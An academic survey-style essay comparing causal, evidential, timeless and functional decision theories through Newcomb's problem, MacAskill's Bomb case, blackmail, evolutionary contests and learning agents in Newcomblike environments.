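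Greene's success-first argument supports some of TDT's choices, but not TDT's reason for making them. His experiment starts when an agent could first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made his prediction before she was born, the theory she adopts can't affect what he puts in the boxes. Greene thinks that comparing payoffs in such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not how rationally she decides. But a TDT agent would still take one box, as long as the predictor worked out what her computation would return. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair experiment, and his argument doesn't require that one does.

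### Acts and procedures

Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument from success in more everyday terms. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. It would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were a theory that parents had to hide from their children.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replies that the theory he wants his daughter to follow depends on the world she will live in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes and he could see what was inside but she couldn't, he would hope she followed CDT. He doubts that any of these theories would be good for her in practice, because people don't have time to calculate expected utilities constantly, and he thinks she would do better with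 rules of thumb.

MacAskill's more important point is that a standard for right action is different from a good method of deciding. In chess the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who develops her pieces and protects her queen. Similarly, he says, CDT can be the standard for acts even if people do better by using another method to decide. He suggests applying the causal standard separately to everything, including acts and character. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though being a cooperative person is the right way to be, since cooperative people get more chances to cooperate.

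This view is consistent, and it explains why Rachel can wish she were Irene without changing her mind. It is somewhat unsatisfying as advice, though, because it implies that a person should become someone who will later do the wrong thing, but shouldn't do it when the time comes. Replying to MacAskill's draft, Demski argues that distinguishing acts from methods makes the argument for FDT clearer but doesn't defeat it. If they could choose a procedure for later problems, causal and evidential agents would often pick FDT over their own, whereas FDT agents would keep theirs. Demski thinks the best procedures should recommend the best acts. This idea is attractive, but a two-boxer has no obvious reason to accept it.

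### Earning the most from where one stands

Two-boxers can also appeal to earnings. Spencer and Wells define an option's actual value as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. They reject act dominance because of the Frustrater, who ensures that the agent's chosen box is empty. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case where the best act is causally dominated, which suggests that one can reject act dominance whichever theory one favours. Without that principle, Spencer and Wells need another reason to take both boxes, and they base it on what an agent can know about actual value.

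Spencer and Wells argue that a quantity can determine what it is rational to do only if the agent is in a position to be guided by it. In their example, a firefighter has worked out the expected number of rescues for each of three doors and written the numbers on a card. At the fire she finds that she has lost the card. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which was which. Choosing between those two at random would give 5 expected rescues, so she should take the middle door. The right-hand door had scored 10, but she can't be guided by that estimate because she doesn't remember which door it belonged to.

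In Newcomb's problem the agent can use actual value to decide, because she knows that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. With the Frustrater she can't tell which box is worth more, so the envelope is a sensible choice.

By this measure every two-boxer succeeds, because she leaves with $1,000 more than she would have had if she had taken one box. A supporter of TDT will object to "would have had". Spencer and Wells use a conditional that holds the past fixed, but on the timeless view an agent who had chosen differently would probably have found a different amount in the box. Schwarz thinks ordinary English supports the two-boxer's reading. His example is that if an ordinary box is empty and nothing you do affects its contents, you would get an empty box if you took it. He allows that people may hear the sentence differently when the predictor is extremely reliable. He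 also advises supporters of FDT to stop making claims about such sentences, and he is right to, because facts about English don't determine which conditional an agent should act on.

### The bomb

The argument from earnings is hardest to accept in a case that MacAskill calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left-hand box if he expected her to take the right-hand one. If he expected her to take the left-hand box, he put nothing in it. He was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, he told her that he expected her to take the right-hand box and so put a bomb in the other. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life ahead of her,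 and will never meet another predictor.

Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. MacAskill says that an FDT agent takes the bomb.

Suppose dying this way would be as bad for her as losing an amount of money D. Someone who would go left even on seeing a bomb almost always finds the left box empty and pays nothing. She dies only if the predictor makes a mistake, so her expected loss beforehand is D divided by a trillion trillion. Someone who would go right on seeing a bomb almost always sees one and loses $100. Going left is therefore the better policy if D is less than $100 trillion trillion. If D is $10 million, the expected loss from going left is a tiny fraction of a cent.

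MacAskill's description leaves out what the simulated agent saw. A commenter on the critique noticed that if she saw an empty left box, there is no conflict. The agent can go left when the box is empty and right when it holds a bomb. The predictor will foresee that she goes left when the box is empty, so she will almost never see a bomb, and when she does, she can pay $100 and live.

| Policy | Expected loss if the simulated agent saw a bomb | Expected loss if she saw an empty box |
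|---|---|---|
| Always go left | D / 10²⁴ | D / 10²⁴ |
| Go left if the box is empty, right if it holds a bomb | about $100 | $100 / 10²⁴ |
| Always go right | $100 | $100 |

So an agent who follows FDT burns only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. We can easily specify that she did, which makes the problem a real one.

MacAskill thinks that an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should take the best one. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs, and he thinks that FDT violates it and that no theory should. The agent can see the bomb, so she can tell that going right is better without using probabilities. He considers this violation worse than any strange advice that follows from CDT or EDT.

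Demski answers that the agent should not ignore how she got there. In the problem as described, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that a person who goes left will avoid the bomb. Complaining about the one who meets it is like complaining about a bet at excellent odds after it has lost. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT's treatment of these cases differently, by stressing that the agent's choice and the predictor's prediction both depend on her decision procedure, just as the answers of two people doing the same sum both depend on addition.

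The comparison with a bet is only partly fair, because a gambler who has lost can't take her stake back, while the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and walk away. She is in effect being asked to honor a lost bet that nobody will enforce. The shared procedure doesn't directly help her either, because a two-boxer can agree that the prediction depended on it and still ask why that should matter now that the bomb is in view.

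One commenter who uses UDT concedes more than this. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. A selfish person might reason that she should go right, because going left will kill her if she is real, and her choice has no further consequences for her if she is simulated. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without representing which person in a history is *me*. The commenter thinks this may not matter for designing an artificial agent but could matter for people, whose values plausibly are selfish in this way.

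A timeless agent can go right by treating the bomb as settled. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski equates TDT with the version of FDT that updates on what it sees, which allows this. But an agent who treats the bomb as settled should also treat her rescue from the desert as settled, and she will then refuse to pay the driver. If she instead recomputes whether she is rescued, she should also recompute whether there is a bomb, and she will go left.

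She might try using the bomb only as evidence about whether the predictor made a mistake this time, but that gives her no stable answer. If she expected to go right, the bomb suggests that he read her correctly, so she supposes that he would also have foreseen her going left and would have put no bomb in the box. Going left then seems free. If she was completely certain that she would go left, the bomb shows that he misread her, so she supposes that it would be there anyway and prefers to go right. TDT can therefore avoid the bomb, but apparently only by giving up what made it attractive in Parfit's hitchhiker.

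### Blackmail, parents and a dog

Schwarz thinks FDT's advice is just as bad in less exotic cases. In one example, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at telling who would pay, and nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz says that of course the victim should pay. An FDT agent may refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed.

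How accurate the blackmailer must be for refusing to be the better policy depends on the sums. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer misjudges payers and refusers with the same probability *e*. A refuser then expects to lose *e* × $1,000,000, and a payer expects to lose (1 − *e*) × $1. Refusing is better only if *e* is less than about one in a million. A reader who defended FDT in reply to Schwarz was therefore right that it doesn't always lead people to refuse, even over a dollar. But Schwarz needs only one case in which it does, and he can specify a blackmailer who is accurate enough.

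Schwarz doesn't think the blackmail case refutes functional decision theory (FDT). He thinks it is insane to refuse to pay, while FDT's supporters think it is irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. But he disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the blackmail they never face. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count it. To test decision theories, though, he prefers to ask which one gives better results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to be in them. Selfish agents who follow causal decision theory generally do better on this test, but he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

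He also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to lose even by the engineer's standard. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might never have existed. If a childless life is worth 100, life with children 90 and not existing 0, and *p* is the probability that his father would have made the same choice, then FDT values having children at 90 and not having them at 100 × (1 − *p*). A man who follows FDT therefore has children if *p* is above 10%. A causal agent with the same father has no children and gets 100 instead of 90.

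One reader of Schwarz's post objected that the two sons face different problems. The causal son chooses between a good life and a worse one, while the FDT son's alternative to a worse life is no life at all. This objection assumes FDT's own view of what would have happened, as do the replies about simulated timeless agents. Another reader's example is harder to dismiss as metaphysics. Alice owes Fred for walking her dog. She has read about FDT and worked out that it would require Fred to return $9 if she paid him $20 and later asked for some of it back. This amuses her so much that she pays him $20 instead of $10. When she asks for the $9, an FDT Fred compares keeping $11 with having received only $10, and returns the money. Alice didn't check which theory Fred follows, so a causal Fred would also receive $20, and he would keep all of it.

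Another case from the same discussion is awkward for CDT, and Schwarz found it perplexing. Three pilots who reason alike, from the same data, steer a plane by majority vote. They should fly on if they are all well, but divert to the nearest airport if something has gone wrong with one of them. A causal pilot notices that her vote matters only if the other two disagree, in which case something has probably gone wrong, so she votes to divert. The other two reason in the same way, and the plane never reaches its destination. A timeless pilot would treat the three votes as results of one computation and vote to fly on. Schwarz says that such a problem would be fairly easy to set up, unlike Newcomb's problem. He isn't sure that it counts against CDT, since one might instead blame whoever designed the voting system.

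### Whether the theories can be compared at all

Some critics think that these disputes can't be settled because the theories differ on what an agent is. As usually presented, CDT and EDT treat an agent as a particular physical thing, such as one person in one room. TDT and FDT treat an agent as something more like a computation, which may run in several places. When two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent therefore faces another player, while a timeless agent is in a sense both players. If the causal and timeless agents face different problems, it means little to say that one did better.

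The critics illustrate this with an invented theory on which an agent is her genes. Identical twins who followed it would each assume that the other must choose alike, so they would cooperate and earn more than twins who followed CDT. Nobody would take their higher earnings as a reason to think that people are their genes. The critics think we should decide what agents are before we compare theories. If agents are computations, CDT becomes TDT, and an agent who follows evidential decision theory might smoke in the lesion problem because she would know that her procedure set her apart from other smokers.

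One reply is that the genetic theory can fail. If one identical twin follows it and the other follows CDT, the first cooperates and the second defects, so with the usual payoffs the first gets 1 and the second gets 4. Following the theory gave the first twin a false belief about the second. A timeless agent who knows which computation her opponent runs doesn't make that mistake. The critics can answer that this is a point about accurate beliefs, so the argument should be about accuracy, not winnings.

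They are right about that, but the winnings can still be compared. Someone could build a timeless machine and a causal machine, copy each of them, let each play against its copy, and count the money without any opinion about what an agent is. The timeless machines would win 3 each and the causal ones 2 each. But the count wouldn't show whether the causal machine had made a mistake, or whether playing against one's own copy is a fair test.

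### Contests and learning agents

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has FDT agents compete directly with followers of other theories in a simulated population. Topper's view is that all the theories are attempts to maximise expected utility, so the one to use is whichever does it most effectively, unless something better comes along. Topper argues that FDT's advantage extends beyond the familiar puzzles to more classical games.

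The contest tests FDT and not TDT, although the two agree in a simple game between copies. It also can't test the hardest part of either theory, which is finding out which players run the same function. Nobody has a rule for doing this, but in a simulation the programmer already knows and can tell the players.

Who wins such a contest also depends heavily on who meets whom. Suppose that players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma meet their own exact copy in a share *m* of their games, and know it. In the rest they meet a stranger from a large population, in which a share *t* are timeless and the others causal. Timeless players cooperate with strangers only if *t* is above one half. With payoffs from 1 to 4, the averages are then:

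Timeless: 3m + (1 − m)(1 + 2t)

Causal: 2m + (1 − m)(2 + 2t)

The timeless players are ahead by 2*m* − 1. When *t* is below one half, everyone defects against strangers, and the timeless players are ahead by *m*.

| Share of games against one's own copy | Timeless lead when they are a minority | Timeless lead when they are a majority | If the more successful type spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1 | timeless players fall to half |
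| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | the population settles near half and half |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | timeless players take over |

The result depends largely on the value chosen for *m*. A contest like this can show which procedure would spread under given conditions, which is useful if those conditions resemble real ones.

Even if cooperators took over, they might not be using FDT. Schwarz points out that evolution could produce the same behaviour by changing what agents care about. In his version of the dilemma between clones, each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A causal agent who cared about her clone's years in prison as much as her own would compare their total years. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 if she does too and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 either way.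 So she stays silent. Similarly, a proud causal agent would refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would build agents like these for a world like ours, where almost nobody meets Newcomb's predictor.

A different approach is to give agents no decision theory and let them learn from what they earn. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), James Bell and colleagues studied agents that estimate the average reward of each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate, while the environment responds to their policy. They proved that such an agent can settle on a policy only if every action it takes is the best available given that policy. This condition is close to Jeffrey's requirement of ratifiability, and it prevents these agents from settling on the policy that earns most in some environments.

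In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns only from its earnings can end up earning less over time. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability *x*, and the predictor knows *x* but can't foresee the result of each random choice. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability *x*. Taking one box then pays *x* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both pays $1,000 more. The agent sees this difference in its record whatever *x* is, so it takes both boxes more and more often, and *x* falls towards zero. The agent ends up with about $1,000 a round.

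If the predictor could foresee each individual choice with 99% accuracy, the same agent would average $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two, so it would learn to take one. These agents have no logical nodes and don't reason about their own computation, so neither result tests TDT. But an agent that repeats whatever has paid best can learn to choose like a causal agent or an evidential one, depending on how much the predictor can foresee.
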